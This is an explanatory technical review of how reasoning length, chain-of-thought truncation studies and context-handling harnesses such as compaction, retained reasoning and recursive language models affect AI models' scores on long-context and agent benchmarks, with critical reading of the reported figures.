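Reasoning raised all three models' scores over both ranges, but two of them lost a larger share of their score as the range grew than they did without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to make these models better at long tasks without making them less sensitive to length.

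### The eight-needle test near a million tokens

The largest recent improvement is on MRCR, a retrieval test that OpenAI released in 2025. In its hardest version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one. This is harder than an ordinary needle test because the other seven replies closely resemble the right one. Huang and colleagues used it as their retrieval test.

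*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its current flagship model, reports that Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released two months earlier, scored 73.8%.

| Model | Published | Tested by | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | May 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Average from 8,000 to a million | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Average from 8,000 to a million | 49.7% |
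| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | OpenAI | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | OpenAI | 512,000–1,000,000 | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | 256,000–512,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | 512,000–1,000,000 | 96.3% |

The scores from May are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's because Huang and colleagues gave credit only for exact matches and averaged the results across all input lengths. Their averages include short inputs, on which both models did much better, so the scores near a million tokens were probably below 50%. The size of GPT-5.2's context window may also have affected its score.

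Willison (2026) repeated these figures in *GPT‑6 Astra* on the day of the release and wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". He had not yet tried the model, so his note doesn't independently confirm the result. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its own models and reported the best score at any reasoning effort. Its table leaves the entries for Claude and Gemini blank.

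Yen and colleagues, who do not sell a model, provide independent support for a weaker claim. They found that leading models from all three companies made few recall errors at 512,000 tokens. For these models, finding a fact that the input states outright is nearly a solved problem, and Astra's scores suggest that this now extends to picking one of eight near-copies. The evidence suggests that combining and tracking facts is still difficult. As a group, the models that recalled facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens often failed to beat a simple guess when they had to track cups, coins or market orders. Yen and colleagues did not test Astra, and its needle scores do not show whether it would do better at tracking.

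## Measurements of wasted text in chains of thought

On long inputs, some reasoning models used up their token limit on steps irrelevant to the question. Models also write unnecessary text when the question is short. Researchers measure how much by comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning, or by cutting a chain of thought short and checking whether the model could already answer.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

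In the original experiments of Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting barely helped with single-step problems. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, concluded that the gains come mostly from mathematics and other problems that involve manipulating symbols.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so asking for one helps them less. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested the request on models with and without trained reasoning. Models without trained reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. The report dates from June 2025, but newer reasoning models probably need the request just as little.

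### Switching trained reasoning on and off

Some open models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compares them in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on questions that a bright middle-school student could solve. The team, from the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind, presented the study at the ACL conference in July 2026. The table gives results for the largest model. The date questions ask, for example, which date is 1,000 days from today, and get harder from level 1 to level 5.

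| Questions | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Words without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First-grade math | 97.4% / 100% | 47 / 320 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% / 91.5% | 118 / 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% / 99.4% | 71 / 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% / 52.5% | 309 / 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% / 45.4% | 324 / 3,336 |

On the easiest questions, the model wrote several times as much text and scored about three points higher. On simple reasoning tasks, reasoning helped mainly models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that only require recalling a fact, it made almost no difference at any model size.

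Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is useful only in a narrow middle range, and that on the hardest date questions more of it is "pure overthinking". The second conclusion contradicts their own results, in which reasoning added 20 points at level 3 and 37 at level 5.

They also estimate that 80% of the extra text on GSM8K brought no measurable gain. They don't explain the figure, but it is close to the share of questions on which reasoning did not improve the result. If that is where it comes from, they count reasoning as wasted whenever it didn't improve the result, even though nobody could have known beforehand which questions needed it.

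### How truncation probing works

Truncation probing shows at which point in a chain the reasoning stopped helping, which comparing the two modes doesn't. Researchers let a model write a complete chain of thought and split it into steps, for instance at blank lines. They keep only the first step, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and have the model answer. Then they repeat this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on up to the full chain. All the cuts come from one chain on one question, so the question's difficulty stays the same.

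Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, published in October 2026, collect several answers at each cut and define two measures. Let L(k) be the number of tokens in the first k of n steps, P(k) the share of right answers after those steps, and k* the earliest cut at which that share is highest. Then

Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

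Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Here is an invented chain of 1,000 tokens, with 16 answers at each cut:

| Tokens kept | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 16 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

Accuracy first reaches its highest value at token 500, so the Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 500/1,000, or 50%. The Accuracy Degradation is 87.5 − 75, or 12.5 percentage points. If the last cut had also produced 14 right answers, the ratio would still be 50% but the degradation would be zero. The second half of the chain would then take extra time and money without reducing accuracy.

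### How much text comes after the best point

Guan and colleagues tested six open models on 963 questions from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each model wrote 16 chains per question. The researchers cut the chains about every 256 tokens and collected 16 answers at each cut.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
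|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% / 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% / 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% / 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% / 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 36.3% / 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

By this measure, almost two thirds of the reasoning came after the earliest best point. MATH-500 had the most surplus text but lost the least accuracy, so a high ratio doesn't imply a large loss. Most of the later steps changed nothing. Reasoning as a whole still doubled the models' average accuracy.

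Both measures are probably too high, because they depend on picking the best of many noisy measurements. In another invented chain, reasoning makes no difference, and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 31 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will average about 75%. The Accuracy Degradation would then be about 25 points, although the model's true accuracy never fell, and the Overthinking Ratio would be around one half, because the cut with the highest measured accuracy can fall anywhere in the chain.

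Guan and colleagues recalculated their results with fewer answers per cut to check how much the number of answers matters. The average ratio was 74.7% and the degradation 11.1 points with 4 answers, 66.2% and 9.3 points with 12, and 64.3% and 9.0 points with all 16, so both were still falling. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. On that assumption, a rough extrapolation to an unlimited number of answers gives a ratio near 50% and a degradation of about 7 points.

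The estimate should also be lower because the model could finish its reasoning in the answer, where tokens weren't counted. After each cut, it could write up to 4,096 tokens of answer, and for most questions its instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning in the answer probably explains how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, could solve 82% of MATH-500 problems with no separate reasoning.

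In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (May 2026), Zhai, Yan and colleagues closed this loophole by allowing only 64 tokens after each cut. They tested four models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three chains per problem. Of the 2,520 chains, they kept the 1,880 that ended in a right answer. They define redundancy as the share of a chain's steps that come after the first cut at which the model answers correctly. For the same small model on MATH-500, they found 61% redundancy, whereas Guan and colleagues found a ratio of 82%. The samples and definitions also differ, so the 64-token limit may explain only part of the gap.

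Redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, at least half of the chains needed only their first step. One MATH-500 problem says that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 could give the answer, 0, after the first of its 86 steps. In the rest, it derived the result again and considered other questions, such as the base of the logarithm. But on a problem about number bases, it needed all 45 of its steps.

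When the researchers gave the same shortened chains to a different model, GPT-4o mini, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. The largest drop, almost 60 points, was for Qwen3-30B. The first step of a chain often just restates the problem, so Qwen3 may have worked out its answers without using the chain. Zhai and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500 is also given as 69% in the main results but about 76% in a check of the splitting method, and the difference is unexplained.

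In a separate test, they deleted one step at a time from the middle of the chains. This changed the answer for only 0.9% of the steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. The other steps couldn't necessarily all be deleted at once, though. If a chain states a result twice, either copy can be deleted as long as the other remains.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Surplus text is a more serious problem when it makes a model abandon a right answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues call this "harmful overthinking" in *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026), and call surplus text that leaves the answer unchanged "verbose overthinking". They cut chains at every line break and recorded whether the model was right at any cut and whether it was right at the end.

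Qwen3 answered 55.8% of the GPQA questions correctly. Stopping each chain at the first cut that gave a right answer raised its accuracy to 77.9%, and the difference of 22.1 points is the rate of harmful overthinking. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the same method raised accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%. InternS1, another open model, showed gaps of 20 and 33 points. In five models that answer questions about images, the rate of harmful overthinking averaged about 10%.

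A right answer at a single cut is weak evidence that the model had solved the problem. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved questions, against 11% for multiple choice), where lucky guesses are rarer. This rules out blind guessing as the whole explanation. But a model may try several plausible answers in its chain, and a cut just after the right one counts as a solution even if the model had no good reason to prefer that answer.

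Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split chains of thought into sub-thoughts, each with its own answer, and label whether each sub-thought checked, corrected or abandoned the one before. They found two patterns in chains with at least three different answers. Qwen3-235B was an "Explorer", meaning that the right answer could appear anywhere in the chain and the model often went on to other answers after finding it. Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were mostly wrong, and they reached the right one near the end and then checked it repeatedly. Late Landing mostly wastes text, but the Explorer pattern can also lose a right answer.

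Some losses are clearly real mistakes. In one of Caldarella and colleagues' examples, a model counts six missing bricks in a picture, then wrongly writes that two are missing on the right side and changes its answer to five. The researchers had another model classify 4,842 harmful chains. Most of the errors were faulty logic or misread images, and calculation errors were not the main cause for any model on any benchmark.

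### Stopping without the answer key

Researchers used the answer key to find all of these stopping points. A model partway through a chain has only the text so far, which may not show whether its current answer is right.

With the answer key and a free choice of stopping point in every chain, Guan and colleagues matched the accuracy of full reasoning using 14.2% of the tokens. They needed 35.0% when all 16 chains for a question had to share one token limit, and 71.4% when the only choice for each question was between full reasoning and none. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on knowing how a particular chain will turn out. This can't be predicted from the question alone, because the Overthinking Ratios of two chains by the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average.

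Three of the studies also tried simple stopping rules that work without the answer key:

| Rule for stopping | Models and task | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in a row mention the same last number | DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 1,369 → 432 words | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| Same answer for five steps in a row | Models for questions about images | 17.2 → 8.9 steps | 66.5% → 64.3% |
| Two checks in a row | Qwen3-32B, dates | 4,000 → 1,874 words | 83.8% → 68.9% |
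| Three checks in a row | Qwen3-32B, dates | 4,000 → 2,463 words | 83.8% → 80.2% |
| Two checks in a row | Qwen3-235B, dates | 2,722 → 1,315 words | 52.9% → 62.2% |

The first rule failed because DeepSeek-R1 often repeats an intermediate number before the final calculation. The shorter chains lowered accuracy in four of the five rows. In the last row, Qwen3-235B did better with half the text, which is good evidence of waste. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned their rules on the same kind of question they report results for, so the rules may do worse on other kinds.

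Caldarella and colleagues say that the second rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. A shortened chain cannot contain a right answer that was missing from the full one, so with accuracy at 64.3% the rate could not have exceeded about 12%. Whatever the correct rate, the rule did not make the models more accurate.

### The value of checking

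Checking an answer can be worthwhile even when the answer turns out to be right and the check looks redundant afterwards. In an invented example, a model's answer is right 80% of the time halfway through its chain. In the second half, the model corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones, so accuracy rises to 88.4%. Someone who studied only the chains that end with a right answer would call the second half redundant in 89% of them, because the answer was already right at the halfway point, even though the second half reduced errors across all chains by 42%.

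Zhai and colleagues exclude chains that end in a wrong answer, so this applies directly to their estimates. Guan and colleagues include those chains, but still choose the best place to cut each chain in hindsight.

Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof that overthinking is unavoidable if training rewards right answers regardless of length, but their conclusion is wrong for a language model that can detect when it has finished. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They conclude that no strategy with a finite expected length can be optimal. But a language model that can detect when it has finished can stop at the Kth success, which takes K/p attempts on average (ten if K = 5 and p = 0.5) and always earns the reward. They miss this strategy because they treat the number of successes as independent of the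 decision to stop.

The theorem does hold for a model that cannot tell whether it has finished, but for such a model each further attempt raises the chance of a right answer, so the extra text is useful. This leaves only the weaker claim that such rewards don't discourage unnecessary text, which also applies to the training of R1-Zero.

### Long chains, hard questions and underthinking

Long chains are more often wrong, but this alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more errors. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 by length, accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and 44.4% in the longest tenth. Some of the longest chains may also have hit the 8,192-token limit before reaching an answer. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy in the longest tenth was 84.4%, higher than in most of the other tenths.

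The same confound affects a result from Caldarella and colleagues. They found that 100 steps after a model first reached a right answer, the chance that it was still right had fallen to about 20%. Only long chains continue for another 100 steps, and those come disproportionately from questions the model struggled with.

Models' reasoning contains a smaller share of redundant text on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, that share fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for a smaller model derived from it.

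A model can also stop too early, which researchers call underthinking. Truncation probing can't detect this, because it only examines cuts before the model's own stopping point. A model that stopped just before reaching the solution could have an Overthinking Ratio of zero. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *OptimalThinkingBench* to evaluate both failures together. On its simple questions, they count reasoning as excessive if it doesn't improve on the same model's answers without reasoning. A test with only such questions would give the best score to a model that never reasons, but that model would do poorly on AIME. The six models in Guan and colleagues' study solved 13% of AIME problems without reasoning and 67% with it.

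### Open and closed models

All four studies that cut chains short used open models for their main measurements. Truncation probing requires the full text of a chain and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Companies such as OpenAI hide the raw reasoning of their closed models, so outsiders can count the tokens but can't cut the chain. Even the Google researchers analysed only models from other developers, as Zhang and colleagues state.

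Token counts vary widely among the open models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 4,963 reasoning tokens in Guan and colleagues' tests and answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B averaged 10,970 tokens and answered 74.0% correctly. GPT-OSS-20B also had the lowest Overthinking Ratio, at 41.1%, while the other five models ranged from 65% to 74%. OpenAI's closed models may be similarly concise, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that.

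Tomlinson and colleagues provide more direct evidence by setting word limits for GPT-5.2. Their results suggest that this leading closed model also wrote more than it needed, at least on two artificial tasks.

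## Tests that change what the model is shown and leave its weights alone

A model that fails late in a long task may lack the ability to do it, or its context may no longer hold the information it needs. To tell which, researchers keep the weights fixed and change only the harness, the software that controls what information is kept and shown to the model at each step. If the score rises, the model probably already had the ability, and its earlier failures came from a memory problem that engineering can fix.

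This holds only if the harness doesn't solve the task for the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness people had built by hand for one puzzle game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly measured how well the builders understood the game. A fair test changes only general settings, such as whether old text is kept or summarized. A fall in the score is harder to interpret than a rise, because the new harness may have dropped something the model needed.

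### Lost memory in the ARC-AGI-3 games

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 2D puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score on each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 100%, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

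GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it could finish commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

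OpenAI passed Sol's earlier reasoning back to it, a setting called retained reasoning, and replaced deletion with compaction. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

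The drop in output matters for the debate about overthinking because the harness had caused much of the text that made Sol seem to spend far too long on every move. That text was overhead in Hellerstein's sense, produced because the harness made the model rederive what it had already worked out.

The improvement may be smaller than the tripled score suggests, because the scoring formula squares efficiency. A model that completed the same levels with 41% fewer actions would show the same rise. But Sol also completed new levels, so efficiency can't explain the whole rise. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for its two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

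OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Its post ends by advising developers to use its Responses API with both settings, and to rely on evaluations that do the same. The post appeared days after Claude Opus 5 set an official record of 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score directly with Sol's 38.3%, but the two come from different sets of games. Sol scored higher on the public set than on the official one even with the same harness (13.3% against 7.8%), so its 38.3% on the public set doesn't show that it had overtaken Opus 5.

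François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He considers harnesses built for the benchmark off limits but thinks general settings that any API user can turn on are fair. He said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

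In September 2026 ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on games that are not public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at every level of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, the model must select what to record in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
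|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. The extra thinking therefore seems to have partly made up for lost memory. However, the Provider Adapter scores were so close to 100% that they left little room for improvement, so more thinking might still help with that harness on harder games. With no reasoning, the Standard harness scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. This doesn't fit the pattern, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.

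The Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even when the model was set not to reason. A model at that setting should have little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from compaction and a fuller record of the game.

Across the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, runs with the Provider Adapter were also about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

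Some of the progress on this benchmark came from a new model rather than better memory. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of the new model with that of better memory. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol had reached only 38.3%, on the public games. Astra also seems to make better use of a poor memory, because it writes dense notes in its own shorthand. In one game, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a whole sequence of planned moves.

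ARC Prize is keeping the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes scores comparable. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. ARC Prize now reports both results. The higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do in a product, since developers can turn on the same features.

### Short recaps in place of long histories

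The ARC-AGI-3 harness hurt models by throwing text away. But agents may also be carrying around a lot of text that they don't need. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, a study that Nvidia published in November, compared three ways of handling an agent's history:

- With full history, every action and result stays in the context until the task ends.
- With threshold compaction, the harness stops the model once the context reaches a set length and tells it to write a recap. A new conversation then starts with only the task and the recap.
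- With single-action compaction, the model updates its recap and starts afresh after every action.

Ordinary summaries worked poorly as recaps because they give weight to everything that happened. The best recaps focused on the remaining work and included a near-verbatim copy of the task, the current step and plan, and any facts or file locations needed later.

One paper tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, with context limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, threshold compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 for Sol. From these and other tests, the paper concludes that long contexts are not necessary.

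The title claims more than this experiment can support, because most of the histories were short. On the coding and terminal benchmarks, the median context with full history was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. At the loosest setting, which compacted at 36,000 tokens, the median run on those benchmarks never compacted. Sol's best result, a gain of 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues), came at this setting. That gain shrank to 0.6 points when the limit was lower and compaction more frequent, so it may be mostly chance. Opus's gain of 5.6 points amounts to five tasks out of 89. A few runs with full history grew to 130,000 tokens or more, but little can be learned about them from an average over all tasks.

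Single-action compaction is a better test, because no run can avoid it:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, single action | Median peak context, full history | Median peak context, single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
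| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

Losses of 2 to 3 points are small for a model that keeps only its own recap after each command. This is good evidence that strong models can work from a short written summary, at least on software tasks of this size.

Smaller open models coped less well. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all five tested scored lower on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. It wrote so much at each step that it could make little progress between compactions.

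### Estimated and actual savings

Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made these long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper for Opus and 2.4 to 5.0 times cheaper for Sol. They inferred these savings from three open models, which generated text 3.6 to 7 times faster on H100 chips when the window shrank from 256,000 to 16,000 tokens. They assumed that Opus and Sol would become cheaper at a similar rate.

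At list prices on SWE-bench Verified, compaction cut the bill for Opus by 10% to 30% but raised it for Sol by 10% to 21%, because Sol wrote more output and reread less cached text, which is cheap. The estimate also prices full history as if context lengths were spread evenly up to the maximum window, but half of Opus's runs ended below about 32,000 tokens. Shorter contexts do save memory and time because the KV cache grows with context length, but how much a customer saves depends on whether the provider passes this on.

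### What a recap must lose

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction is bound to fail. An agent tosses coins with a tool, the results are added to its history, and it is later asked for the outcome of one particular toss. Once there are more tosses than bits in the recap of the history, two different histories must share the same recap, as with the short summaries in Tomlinson and colleagues' proof.

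*KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for storing an agent's past context, makes the same argument about compaction in general: the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will be asked. Belcak and colleagues reply that the harness can save every message to a file and let the agent search it. The tosses are then still available outside the context, but the agent has to realize that it should look for them and be able to find the right line.

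Coding agents already have something like this file, because their changes stay in the code. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) followed agents through several compactions in a row. The history to be compacted grew in both search and coding tasks, but results got worse on search and better on coding. *CompAct-Bench* suggests that some progress survives in the environment, while other information exists only in the history.

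The Nvidia results fit this. On FRAMES, where an agent must combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, threshold compaction lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points for both models at all four settings. The losses are modest, but they are more consistent than on any other benchmark in the study.

### Reading only what is needed

Selective reading removes the need to recap a long document because the model never reads all of it. The document stays in a file, and the agent searches for key terms and opens short passages around the matches. Belcak and colleagues compared this with placing the whole input in the context on seven benchmarks. Selective reading changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for Sol.

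The largest gains are suspect. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but the needle test went up to about 500,000, RULER used inputs of 256,000 and 500,000, and BABILong went up to a million. Belcak and colleagues don't say how they handled inputs that didn't fit. With the full input, Opus found exactly 75 of 125 needles and Sol exactly 100, as if they had failed every question at the longest lengths. Sol's window is large enough for all of these inputs, and Yen and colleagues found that leading models recall facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens, so Sol's 25 misses seem more likely to come from a cap on the input or a fault in the baseline than from a real failure to find the needles.

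AA-LCR avoids the problem because its sets of real documents average only about 100,000 tokens. Selective reading raised Opus's score from 65% to 84% and Sol's from 82% to 83%. But the agent that read selectively also wrote about 3,000 output tokens per question, while the model with the full input wrote fewer than 500. On LongBench v2, where the agent and the full-input model wrote similar amounts, selective reading lowered Opus's score by 0.4 points and raised Sol's by 1.8. Some of the gain on AA-LCR may therefore come from the extra reasoning.

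Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, always had the model choose one of four replies and changed only the text that came before the task. This text was drawn from invented conversations of about 157,000 characters between a user and an assistant. One condition used only the sentences most similar to the current request, about 5% of the text.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
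|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| First 5% of the history | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Most similar 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Whole history | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the relevant passage | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The models did about as well with the well-chosen 5% as with the whole text, although for 39% of the questions that 5% contained none of the relevant sentences. The more important result is in the last row, where both models scored 15.6 points higher with the relevant passage alone than with everything, so irrelevant text was still hurting one of the strongest models of late 2026. As in Chroma's test on past conversations, someone had marked the relevant passage in advance, so the result shows how much models could gain from better selection.

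Selection can also leave out something essential. If a user mentions a preference and later asks the assistant to forget it, a short context can keep the preference and drop the request. On questions involving such requests, scores were 16.7 points lower with the selected sentences than with the whole history, and 33.3 points lower with summaries of the same length.

### Recursive language models

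When every line of an input matters, searching for a few passages doesn't help, so a recursive language model divides the input up. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially sees only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of these calls. The code stores the answers in further variables, and only a short excerpt of its printed output returns to the main model's context.

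The tests used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. OOLONG asks questions that require classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions about a thousand documents.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive harness, code only | Recursive harness, code and calls |
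|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |

The first two rows are the cleaner evidence, because those inputs fit easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. On OOLONG, code alone did worse than plain GPT-5, so the gain came from adding the calls, but that gain of 12 points is only six answers out of 50. On OOLONG-Pairs, most of the gain came from code. The answer is a long list of pairs, which a program can produce far more reliably than a model can write out, so this gain partly reflects a tool that plain GPT-5 did not have.

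Compaction scored 0.1 on the same task. Nearly every pair of entries matters there, so a summary has nothing it can safely drop, much as with the coin tosses. (The compaction agent did use the weaker GPT-5-nano to write its summaries.)

The method can also lower scores. On LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, mostly through gains in logic and chess, but the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the prompt explained how to break down the problems, the harness beat plain GPT-5.2 in every subject, but people were then supplying part of the solution. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, also reported lower scores on a simple needle test. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100% on its own, 85% with the recursive harness, and 70% when the calls could make further calls.

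Costs vary widely too. On OOLONG, a question cost $0.43 on average with the recursive harness and $0.14 without it. Runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

### When compaction helps little

Most of these studies report averages over tasks of very different lengths. VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, separated long sessions from short ones. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a window of about 49,000 tokens, twice with compaction and twice without. Compaction was not a clear success, although VG and PS work for the company that makes the software and had reason to hope it would be.

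With no time limit, the model solved 53% of long sessions with compaction and 41% without (p = 0.043). Across all sessions, the gain was 6.5 points, which was not quite significant at the usual threshold. With a limit of 45 minutes or 60 turns per session, the solve rate was 3.3 points lower with compaction, a difference well within chance. Writing one recap took a median of 161 seconds. In a separate recall test, a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, showed no detectable difference between compaction and the full history.

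Both long inputs and long reasoning caused sessions to fail, but for this model runaway reasoning was a much bigger problem than a long history. Of 200 sessions without compaction, only 2 ended because the conversation had outgrown the window. In 102, the model produced such a long chain of thought on a single turn that it used up all the remaining space. Compaction left more room for the chain of thought, and that number fell to 85.

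*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, also found that compaction had mixed effects. With compaction, GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on one benchmark, but among agents that tended to stop too early, the share of runs that turned into long repetitive loops rose from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction needed 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls as runs without it.

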